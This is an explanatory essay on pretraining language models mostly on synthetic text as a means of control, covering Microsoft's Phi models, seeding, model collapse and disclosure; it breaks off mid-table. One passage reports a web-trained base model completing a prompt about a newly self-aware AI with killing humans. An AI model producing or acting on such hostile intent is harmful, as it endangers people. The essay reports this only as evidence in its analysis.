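# Pretraining language models mainly on synthetic text as a way to control them

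## What it means to pretrain on synthetic text, and why it might give control

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large amounts of text. Most models learn mainly from text that people wrote on the internet. Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote, and some developers train new models on it, using lessons, exercises, stories and rewritten web pages. The practice became widely known in 2023, when Microsoft Research released the first of its Phi models, small models trained partly or almost wholly on generated textbooks. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as now "a standard component" of training. That study, on how best to rewrite web pages, generated over a trillion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and predicts. A token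 averages about three quarters of an English word.

Much of the early interest was in capability, because the Phi models did well for their size on tests. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who developed the models, also wrote in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* that a dataset made almost entirely by a model had "important implications" for controlling toxic and biased output. A developer who has a model write the training text, instead of collecting what people happened to write on the web, can decide, at least in principle, what goes into it, and so perhaps what the new model will know, write and tend to do.

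### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token from the text so far, over billions or trillions of tokens. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". To continue it sensibly, a model must have learned that hungry people look for food. In another example, Lily wants a cat or a dog and her mother rules out the dog, so the model must infer by elimination that the answer is a cat.

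At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it assigned a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or decent. If a passage contains an insult or a wrong date, the loss falls when the model makes the insult or the wrong date more probable, so the choice of text matters a great deal.

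Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that begins "This category of people is inferior because". An assistant can refuse, but a base model can only finish the sentence, and how it does so depends on what it learned in pretraining.

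Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining phi-4, a later Phi model, on about 10 trillion tokens. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on about 8 billion tokens of example responses, less than a thousandth as much text, followed by two rounds of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet a model follows instructions poorly without post-training, so any test of a finished assistant measures the effects of both stages. Li and colleagues released phi-1.5 without post-training, so its behavior reflects its pretraining text much more directly.

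### What web text carries

Web crawls contain menus, advertisements, gibberish, duplicate pages and angry writing, and models reproduce some of this. Li and colleagues gave Falcon-7B, a base model trained on web text, the start of a sentence about what a newly self-aware AI would do first, and the model completed it with killing humans. They attributed this to science-fiction tropes. This single completion illustrates the worry but doesn't show how common such outputs are.

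Errors are common too. Abdin and colleagues collected tens of millions of problems with solutions from public websites and existing datasets, and found that a significant portion lacked accurate solutions. Even correct human writing can be hard to learn from. A person may work out a mathematics problem and then write the answer at the top of the page, so a model training on that page has to predict the answer before it has seen the working. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the report on the first Phi model, describes similar problems in random samples of public code. Many samples depended on missing files, or only set constants and configured windows, and those with a real algorithm often buried it in poorly documented functions.

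Web data also contains little conversation, only 2.7% according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), although chat is one of the main uses of the finished models. Abdin and colleagues argue that this mismatch affects facts as well as style: if a fact occurs only in forum posts, a model will treat it as improbable in a chat. Filtering out bad pages cannot supply text that the web lacks, and a very strict filter leaves too little to train on.

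### Two ways of making synthetic text

Developers have a model, called the generator, either rewrite existing web pages or compose new textbook-style material. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used both methods and published the prompts. Both methods started with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used the same small generator, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

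One of the pages used for rephrasing was a shop's advertisement for an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a turbocharged engine, for Porsche 911s built from 1978 to 1989. The page repeats the product's name three times among navigation text such as "Home" and "More Views". This is followed by claims of 100% more cooling area than the standard part and 35% more than any rival's, and a list of every year covered. The generator's instructions were to write a full article with the same content in high-quality English like Wikipedia's. It produced three paragraphs, removing the navigation text and shortening the list of years to a range. It kept every sales claim but put them in an encyclopedic tone, and added a claim that the part is "an ideal choice" for owners who want more performance.

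Given a second prompt, the generator turned the same advertisement into questions and answers. Most of the pairs are accurate, but one answer wrongly gives the standard part's cooling area as 100% more than that of the standard part.

The textbook method takes two steps. The generator first reads a web page and outlines a ten-chapter textbook that draws on it, written for grade-school students, college students, experts or the general public. It then writes each chapter from the outline alone, without the original page, and adds exercises with answers. Each chapter is about 450 tokens long, and the whole book is about 5,000. The example outline Kang and colleagues give is for a general-audience textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. It mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League, which was a minor league, as one of the team's two main training fields. The generator then writes the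 chapters from an outline that contains this mistake, without the source page to check it against.

One example of a finished page comes from Cosmopedia, a public corpus of generated textbooks, stories and articles from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The page's seed (the topic, passage or question that the generator starts from) is an extract from a web page that introduces a discount-rate calculator and cites a book of financial and insurance formulas. The resulting lesson is for grade-school students. After a greeting and a remark that "discount rate" sounds like a big, fancy term, it uses the example of a piggy bank that holds $50 today and that the students expect to hold $60 in a year.

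The two methods differ most in where the facts come from. Rephrased text takes its facts from the source page, whether or not they are true. In a generated textbook, the seed may determine little more than the subject, and the generator supplies the rest from what it learned in its own training. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation and favors rephrasing, says text generated from scratch is limited by the cost and "idiosyncrasies" of the large models that generate it, and that rephrasing gives wider coverage at lower cost.

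### Why a generator needs seeds

Gunasekar and colleagues warn that asking a model for a textbook over and over, even a million times, would produce very homogeneous text, in which the same concepts and solutions recur with small changes, because language models tend to follow the most probable path. Eldan and Li had this problem when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for children's stories, which stayed very repetitive even at a high temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often.

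Newer models still repeat the same few story elements. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving four current models five wordings of the request "write a story", a thousand times each. At least one of just 11 words occurs in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2%, and a character called Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary English novels. This repetition did not come from the web. For the one model with public training data, the 11 words are rare in the pretraining text and occur in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training.

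Researchers dispute how far this sameness extends beyond fiction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that answers to the same request resemble each other simply because they share a subject. They found that between 20% and 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, though some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison. The lighthouse counts are firmer evidence here because they do not depend on a similarity score.

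Telling the generator what to avoid does not help much. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that banning the overused names led the models to overuse others. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% when the model instead proposed several sets of names for each story and a running count of names already used determined which set to pick.

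Seeds counter the repetition by changing the request each time. Eldan and Li drew up a list of about 1,500 simple words and put a randomly chosen verb, noun and adjective in each prompt. If the list had equal numbers of each, that would allow 125 million combinations. In one case, they asked GPT-3.5 for a story using "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with some dialogue and a bad ending. It wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house. Thunder frightens her and her mother tells her it will pass, but the house shakes and the roof falls in on the decorations. For Cosmopedia, Hugging Face varied the seed text, the format and the audience.

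Seeds also introduce human writing into a synthetic corpus. Many of phi-4's seeds came from web pages, books and code, and Abdin and colleagues report that minor errors in such sources could severely reduce the quality of the text derived from them.

### How synthetic is "largely synthetic"?

No widely known model has been trained only on synthetic text, and the share of it varies a lot among the Phi models. A model wrote all of phi-1.5's corpus of roughly 30 billion tokens, except for 6 billion tokens of filtered computer code. The corpus contained almost no web text apart from any comments and explanations that came with that code. For phi-4, Microsoft drew 40% of training tokens from synthetic text, 15% from rephrased web text, 15% from ordinary web text, 20% from code (some of it synthetic), and 10% from acquired sources such as books and academic papers.

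Even for a single model, the share of synthetic text depends on whether one counts all the tokens processed in training or only the distinct ones. Synthetic and rephrased text together made up 55% of the tokens that phi-4 processed in pretraining, but only about 18% of the distinct tokens in its corpus, because training went through the synthetic text nearly 14 times and the web text little more than once.

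### What control would mean

The hope of control rests on three claims, and each could hold or fail without the others.

The omission claim is that a model does not learn what its developers leave out, so it will not be able to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen if no page in the corpus does. The inclusion claim is that a model acquires what its developers put in. Pages of step-by-step reasoning should yield a model that reasons in steps, and pages in which people admit their mistakes should yield one that admits its own. The inspection claim is that developers know what their corpus contains in a way that nobody can know a crawl of billions of web pages, because they chose the seeds and wrote the prompts.

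Li and colleagues hoped that training on almost no web text would reduce toxic and biased output. They also raise the question of how "controllable or governable" large models can be, but that question is about model size, and a small model trained on web text would share any advantage that comes from being small.

A developer might want to control a model's knowledge, its outputs or its dispositions. Knowledge is what the model has stored and can use, such as facts and methods. Outputs are what it writes in response to a particular prompt. A disposition is a tendency, such as honesty or hostility, that shows across many situations, including ones that the corpus never described. Controlling one of these doesn't necessarily control the others. An assistant that declines to write a fraudulent email may still have the knowledge to write one, and a model trained on text without a particular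 slur can still demean people in ordinary words.

Dispositions are the most ambitious target, and developers have begun using synthetic text to shape them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained Claude on model-written documents about the principles it should follow and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. It reports that Claude's conduct improved and that the improvement lasted through later training. Anthropic still relies on human writing for something more basic, the concepts Claude reasons with. *Claude's Constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default, given how much human text it was trained on.

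## How Microsoft built the Phi training corpora

Most of what outsiders know about the Phi corpora comes from reports by the people who built them. These reports are good evidence of how Microsoft made the text, but weaker evidence that the text is why the models did well, because each new model differed from the last in several ways.

### Stories for small children

The Phi work grew out of TinyStories. In early 2023, models of around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li wondered whether this was because the training text was too broad. A small model trained on Wikipedia has to absorb facts from every discipline while it is still learning how sentences work. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. The stories kept grammar, plot and simple reasoning but left out most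 facts about the world.

Besides the three random words, Eldan and Li gave each prompt a random selection of story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral, so two stories built on the same words could still differ.

In one of Eldan and Li's tests, models continue a story in which Jane tastes her friend Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, wrote that the soup was too bitter, and had Tom apologize and offer bread and cheese. GPT-2 XL, which is about 50 times larger and has essentially the same architecture, had Tom scowl and say that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". The small model does well because the test covers only the kinds of things found in its training stories. Eldan and Li published those stories, so anyone can check what they contain, but Microsoft did not publish the Phi corpora.

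### phi-1: filtered code, textbooks and exercises

In June 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues applied the idea to Python programming. They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three datasets.

The largest part of the corpus was code that people had written. The team started with more than 35 million files and samples from two public collections, about 35 billion tokens, and wanted to keep only the instructive ones. GPT-4 could pick these out, but Javaheripi, one of the developers, says in the talk *The Surprising Power of Small Language Models* that labeling all the Python code this way would have cost around $1 million. The team therefore had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. They used the ratings to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees and needs little computing power, and ran it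 on the rest. About 6 billion tokens passed the filter. Gunasekar and colleagues print one file that the classifier rated highly, a set of short, labeled functions for computing distances between vectors, and one that it rated poorly, a long list of internal settings.

The second dataset was less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. The team varied the textbooks by specifying the topic and the intended audience. A sample lesson explains that a matrix is singular if its determinant is zero, and gives a function to detect such matrices. The lesson is clear and the function works on the example. But the function checks whether the computed determinant is exactly zero, which is unreliable for many other matrices because of rounding errors.

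GPT-3.5 also wrote the third dataset, just under a million exercises totaling about 180 million tokens. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, followed by a solution. In one, the function takes a word and a list of guesses, as in hangman, and returns the letters still to be found. The team varied the exercises by constraining the functions' names.

Microsoft's researchers tested phi-1 on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a Python function and writes the code. After pretraining on the filtered code and the textbooks, phi-1 solved 29% of the problems on the first attempt. After fine-tuning on the exercises, it solved 50.6%. StarCoder, a model 12 times larger that had trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises, had scored 47%.

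These results are striking for so small a model, but they are weaker evidence for pretraining on textbooks than the title *Textbooks Are All You Need* suggests. Synthetic text made up less than a seventh of the pretraining corpus. The jump of more than 20 points came after pretraining, from training on exercises in the same format as the benchmark. Practice with the format could explain some of that jump, although Gunasekar and colleagues report that the exercises also improved the model at tasks the exercises did not cover. There is a separate dispute about contamination, over whether the exercises were too close to the test questions.

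### phi-1.5: a million tokens per topic

phi-1.5 came closest to a fully synthetic corpus. In September 2023, Li and colleagues extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics in areas such as science, daily activities and theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts of their own. A model then wrote about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material. That is a million tokens per topic, far too much for the topic alone to keep the texts different, so the team also put samples of web text into the prompts.

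phi-1.5 has the same size and architecture as phi-1. It trained on 150 billion tokens, 80% of them from the new material and 20% from phi-1's data, which means about six passes through the new text. On Li and colleagues' page for the model, Microsoft gives "a safer model release" as the reason for leaving out generic web text.

By writing code, phi-1.5 solved 40.2% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 14.6% for Llama 2 7B, a model about five times its size. But it scored lower than Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, with 37.6% to Llama's 45.3%. Later Phi models also tended to do better on reasoning than on recall.

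The corpus also affected the model's style and choice of subject. Falcon-7B had completed a sentence about a newly self-aware AI with text about killing humans. Given the same sentence, phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the motives behind its directives, then gave a short lesson on theory of mind, a subject the developers had deliberately included. This fits the inclusion claim, but it is a single completion that the developers selected.

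Li and colleagues write that making a good corpus takes "intricate iterations, strategic topic selection" and an understanding of the gaps in a model's knowledge. That suggests much of the method lay in choices that a short report doesn't convey. They published neither the list of topics nor the prompts.

### Web text comes back

Microsoft soon moved away from an almost wholly synthetic corpus. In December 2023 it released phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Microsoft Research's announcement, *Phi-2*, describes adding web pages chosen for their educational value and quality. In a data summary for phi-2, Microsoft (2025) lists synthetic text from GPT-3.5 and web text from two public collections, Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama. GPT-4 assessed the web text. Microsoft trained phi-2 on this 250-billion-token dataset for between five and six passes. It did not give the split between web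 and synthetic text.

Microsoft's account of how the training data changed from phi-1.5 to phi-2 is inconsistent. A transparency report on phi-2 from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, *Microsoft* (2024), includes a statement from Microsoft that phi-2's data scaled up the sources used for phi-1.5 "with no other material differences". The same report lists Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama as sources for phi-2, but phi-1.5 had used neither.

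phi-2 also differed from phi-1.5 in how training began. Developers usually start a model from random parameters, but the team started phi-2 from phi-1.5's trained ones, adapted to fit the larger network. Javaheripi describes an earlier trial of this technique on phi-1, in which copying the smaller model's parameters repeatedly to fill the larger one raised the HumanEval score from 50.6% to 55.5%. The training data was the same in both cases. Some of phi-2's improvement over phi-1.5 therefore probably has nothing to do with text.

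Microsoft Research announced that phi-2 beat Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times larger, at "coding and math". In its own table, phi-2 led in coding, averaging 53.7 to Llama's 38.3, but trailed in math, 61.1 to 64.1.

By the release of phi-3 in April 2024, web text probably made up most of the training data. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two phases of pretraining for phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The first phase used mostly web text and taught general knowledge and language. The second combined an even more strictly filtered subset of that web text with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and niche skills. Abdin and colleagues later added that the first phase used most of the tokens and that the second was primarily synthetic.

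The filter for phi-3 had the new purpose of removing true, harmless facts that would use up a small model's limited capacity. The developers' example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day. They argue that such a fact might help a very large model, but that a small model's capacity should be kept for reasoning. They call the ideal balance of data for a model of a given size the "data optimal regime", though they say "optimal" is aspirational. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter version on the same data, some scores rose much less than they had between the two smaller sizes, and they suspected that the mixture didn't suit the larger model.

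phi-3-mini scored 68.8% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5's 71.4%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it scored 64.0% to GPT-3.5's 85.8%. For safety, Microsoft relied on post-training and on testers who tried to provoke harmful answers. The hope that synthetic pretraining text would itself make a model safer, prominent in the phi-1.5 report, no longer had a central place.

### Making the synthetic text for phi-4

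phi-4, released in December 2024 with 14 billion parameters, moved back toward synthetic text. Abdin and colleagues had found that phi-3-sized models gained little on reasoning tests from fresh web pages, though models trained without web text did worse on factual questions. They made 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own seeds and its own series of prompts, and put the total at about 400 billion tokens.

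The team first collected seeds by finding web pages, books and code with educational value, cutting them into passages, and scoring each passage for its facts and reasoning. A model attached notes to the passages it extracted. In one printed example, from a genetics paper, the model graded the passage's complexity and the obscurity of its facts, noted that it contained a chain of reasoning, and listed the assumption and conclusion of each step. Later stages used these notes to select passages.

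Other seeds were questions from forums and question-and-answer sites. To judge their difficulty, the team had a model answer each question several times independently and compared the answers. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too ambiguous if the answers had nothing in common. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct.

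This kind of majority voting improves answers only when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model chooses the right one 60% of the time. The majority among 11 independent attempts will then be right about 75% of the time. If the model chooses the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, and voting will put more errors into the corpus than using a single attempt would.

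Microsoft also used models to find chains of deduction in books, scientific papers and code, and to turn the main steps into questions with answers. In a broader rewriting stage, models turned the useful content of passages into exercises, discussions and structured reasoning. For some datasets, a model expanded a single factual snippet into a long conversation, reasoning after each turn about how to make the discussion more complex.

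In self-revision, a model criticizes its own draft against a list of requirements and then rewrites it. Abdin and colleagues print an example that starts from a passage about stress and DNA methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects how genes work. The first draft is a multiple-choice question about what such studies show. The critique rates it poorly because a reader needs no outside knowledge and the wrong options are too easy to reject. The second draft asks how the stress hormone cortisol could influence two classes of change to gene activity. The answer marked correct is that cortisol's dynamic role "enriches research paradigms", which doesn't explain how cortisol could influence either one. The next critique doesn't mention this flaw, but rates the exercise as still too easy for advanced undergraduates. One example can't show how common such flaws were among billions of tokens,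 but the developers chose this one to illustrate the method.

Instruction reversal starts with existing code, for which a model writes an instruction that might have produced it. A model then tries to regenerate the code from the instruction, and the team keeps the pair only if the new version closely matches the original. The training text puts the instruction first, so phi-4 learns to go from request to program. The method uses human work for the code, where mistakes would matter most.

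The developers also ran synthetic code where they could to test whether it worked. This is a stronger safeguard than voting or self-criticism because it doesn't rely on a model to judge the result. Most subjects in a general textbook can't be tested this way.

Abdin and colleagues give this final mixture for pretraining:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes through the data |
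|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rephrased web text | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as books and academic papers | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The second and third rows add up to 580 billion distinct tokens. Elsewhere, Abdin and colleagues give a figure of 400 billion, which matches neither that sum nor either row. They may have counted different stages or categories, but they don't explain the difference.

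### Why synthetic text might be easier to learn from

Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text has advantages over human writing. One is that it is closer to chat, and another is that each token tends to be easier to predict. Human writing may give an answer before the working, but a language model produces each token from the tokens before it, so the steps tend to be small enough for another model to follow. They call this a form of "spoonfeeding".

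Some notation makes the argument more exact. Let $q$ be the generator's probabilities for the next token and $p$ those of the model in training, which I can call the learner. If both work from the same preceding text, the learner's average loss on the generator's output is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, measures how unpredictable the generator's choices are, and training cannot reduce it. The second measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the generator's, and falls to zero when the two match. The generator computed $q$ in a single pass through its network, so at least one network of that kind can match it, whereas no such network is guaranteed to exist for human text.

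The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the formula. phi-4 is probably much smaller than GPT-4o, which its developers call its teacher, and a small network may be unable to match a large one. GPT-4o also had the prompt, the seed and perhaps a critique of an earlier draft, while phi-4 may get only the finished exercise. A sentence that followed easily from the critique can then be hard to predict without it. Text that is easy to predict can also be false, so a fluent textbook can teach errors as easily as facts.

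Abdin and colleagues present the idea as something that "may" happen, and they did not test it separately from the other differences between synthetic and human text. Some of their findings fit it poorly. They found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. They then combined human questions with synthetic answers, which suggests that models were more useful for writing out the reasoning than for deciding what to ask.

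### Too many changes at once

The scores rose steeply across the series, but so did almost everything else:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens processed in pretraining | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | – | 50.6% |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 56.7% | 59.0% |
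| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| phi-3-medium | 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Between phi-1.5 and phi-4, the models grew almost elevenfold and the number of tokens processed in training rose by a factor of more than 60. The closest comparison is between phi-3-medium and phi-4, which are the same size and have similar architectures, but phi-4 trained on twice as many tokens and used a new data mixture and new post-training methods.

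The test procedures also changed. In the phi-3 report, the 14-billion-parameter phi-3-medium scored 53.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62.2% on HumanEval. Abdin and colleagues used a different testing framework and list the same model at 44.6% and 67.8%. Differences of a few points between reports therefore mean little.

Post-training makes it even harder to judge the pretraining text. phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 56.1% to 50.6%, and Abdin and colleagues take its success on such tests as evidence that their methods go beyond copying a teacher. But phi-4 scored 47.3% after the first stage of post-training, and it passed GPT-4o only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The case for the earlier stages is better on MATH, where phi-4 already led GPT-4o by 77.1% to 74.6% after that first stage.

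Microsoft's explanations of its models' weaknesses bear more directly on control. It warns that phi-2 often adds irrelevant text after its answer, and attributes this to a training set made up mainly of textbooks. Abdin and colleagues say phi-4 gives long, elaborate answers to simple problems because its data contained many examples of step-by-step reasoning. They attribute its trouble following detailed formatting instructions partly to synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning. None of these explanations comes from a controlled test. If they are right, developers pass on the habits they write into a corpus, including some they never meant to teach, and a model can lack a skill because its developers didn't think to include exercises for it.

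### What Microsoft has disclosed since

Microsoft continued the series in 2025 with Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-reasoning, and Phi-4-multimodal, which also handles speech and images. It has since begun to replace these models. In November 2026, Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion parameters, replaced Phi-4-mini as the built-in model in Microsoft's Edge browser, according to *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026).

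Microsoft released phi-4 for download under a permissive license, but not the text it was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* (2026) found no released datasets or training code. In 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues said they were omitting details of how they generated phi-1's data "for proprietary reasons". Abdin and colleagues print several prompts used in phi-4's post-training, but for the pretraining text they give only descriptions and a few sample transcripts.

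Microsoft published a summary of phi-4's training data in November 2025, almost a year after the model's release. Its format resembles the one prescribed by the European Union's AI Act. Microsoft (2025) answered "Yes" when asked whether it had used synthetic data, and gave no further details in that section. Elsewhere it mentions textbook-like text for teaching mathematics, coding, common sense and general knowledge, but doesn't name a generator or give amounts.

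The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded the summary against the European template in *Phi-4* (2026). The lab gave it a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest score among the summaries it had assessed.

One answer on the form bears on the claim that developers know what such a corpus contains. Asked whether it had obtained private datasets from third parties other than through commercial licenses, Microsoft replied that it could not provide the information because of the "unavailability of the underlying data", with loss and corruption among the possible reasons. That may be a stock reply, and the question concerned acquired data, not synthetic text. But phi-4's corpus contains both, and Microsoft could not or would not account for all of it.

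## What theory predicts about models trained on generated text

Most theory about training on generated text concerns model collapse, the loss of variety and rare content when models train on the output of earlier models. The core mathematics is fairly simple, and researchers disagree less about it than about whether its assumptions fit a corpus like the ones used to train phi-1.5 or phi-4.

### How rare content disappears

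Suppose a thousand human-written documents include one that mentions a certain village festival, and a model learns them perfectly. On average, the model will then mention the festival in one of every thousand documents it writes. If it writes a thousand, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the festival. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn that the festival exists, and neither can any model trained only on the second one's output. A festival that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

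In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) assume that each model learns its data exactly and trains only on a fixed number of samples from the model before it. They proved that eventually a single item remains, and every later model repeats it. An item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. They also proved that when each model fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the spread shrinks to zero as the number of generations goes to infinity. They call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data.

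They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about church architecture. The ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Performance fell only slightly when the team mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round. The generation method may have sped up the collapse, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so made rare content rarer.

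### The chance that a fact is missing

A corpus can lose a fact in a single round. If a fact appears in a proportion $p$ of the documents that a generator writes, and the documents are independent, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ documents is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Among facts that each appear in one human-written document in a million, about 5% would be missing from three million generated documents if the facts were equally common in generated text. If they were a tenth as common, about 74% would be missing, and reducing that share to 5% would take 30 million generated documents.

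A model may need to see a fact more than once to learn it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, reports that most facts on the web appear rarely and that models often need disproportionately more data to learn them. Suppose a model has to see a fact in ten different documents to retain it, and human text mentions that fact in one document per million. A corpus of 30 million documents would almost certainly contain ten mentions at that rate, but at a tenth of the rate the chance is about 1 in 900. Training on the same text many times, as Microsoft did with phi-4's synthetic data, can reinforce the facts it contains but can't add missing ones.

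The tenfold shortfall is an assumption, but ordinary settings could produce it. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways developers make a generator's output more predictable. One is to lower the temperature. Lowering it to 0.83 makes a word that was 100,000 times less likely than the obvious alternative a million times less likely. The other is to sample only from the most probable tokens, which can reduce a rare word's chance to zero, and then generating more documents would not help.

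There is also some direct evidence that models neglect rarer claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics and sorted the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. Every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 Google results, though newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones. The study didn't measure how much models under-sample any particular fact, and a varied set of claims can include false ones.

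If the seed is a page about the festival, the chance that the generated document mentions the festival rises from almost nothing to near certainty. One well-chosen seed can therefore be more effective at getting the festival into the generated text than a million extra documents produced without it.

The formula is also relevant to the claim that a model won't learn what its developers leave out. The 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text used for phi-1.5 would make 40 million documents of 500 tokens each. If a generator described some dangerous technique in one document in ten million, the corpus would contain about four descriptions on average, and the chance of having none would be about 2%. A developer who wants to leave the technique out therefore still has to search the corpus for it.

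### Why more generated text can stop helping

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues also worked out how missing content affects learning. They assume that facts follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common fact has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. The generator writes only about the $k$ most common facts, and the model in training, the student, memorizes whatever it sees. After $T$ generated samples, the student's error on human data is roughly proportional to

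$$T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More text shrinks only the part that contains $T$. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $k = 1{,}000$, progress levels off after roughly 30,000 samples. About 2.4% of questions would concern facts that never appear in the generator's text, and the student would keep getting those wrong.

A common reply to worries about collapse is that Phi-style training is one generation, not a long chain. Microsoft trained phi-1.5 on text from a larger model and didn't then train a series of successors on phi-1.5's output. This is a good answer to Shumailov and colleagues' proofs, which require endless generations, and to concerns about losses that come only from the generator's limited training data. By Dohmatob and colleagues' formula with $\beta = 1.5$, collapse would take many more than ten generations if each generator in a chain had trained on a thousand times as much data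 as the final student. But if sampling settings, prompts or a list of topics cut off rare facts, the ceiling appears after one generation. In single-round tests, Kang and colleagues found signs of collapse with generated textbooks but not with rephrased web text.

The assumption that students only memorize fits isolated facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, better than skills such as addition, which a student can apply to numbers it has never seen. Dohmatob and colleagues still found some loss of skill in arithmetic. A model trained only on another model's answers about greatest common divisors failed to learn some divisors that it would have learned from correct data.

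### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They analyzed a chain of linear regression models, each of which generates data for the next. If each model trains only on the latest output, the error of the $n$-th model is $n$ times that of the first. If each trains on the original data plus all the output so far, the error is

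$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times that of the first. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. They also considered a growing supply of purely synthetic data, where the error keeps rising, but slowly:

| Data used to train each new model | Error of 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
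| Latest output only, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
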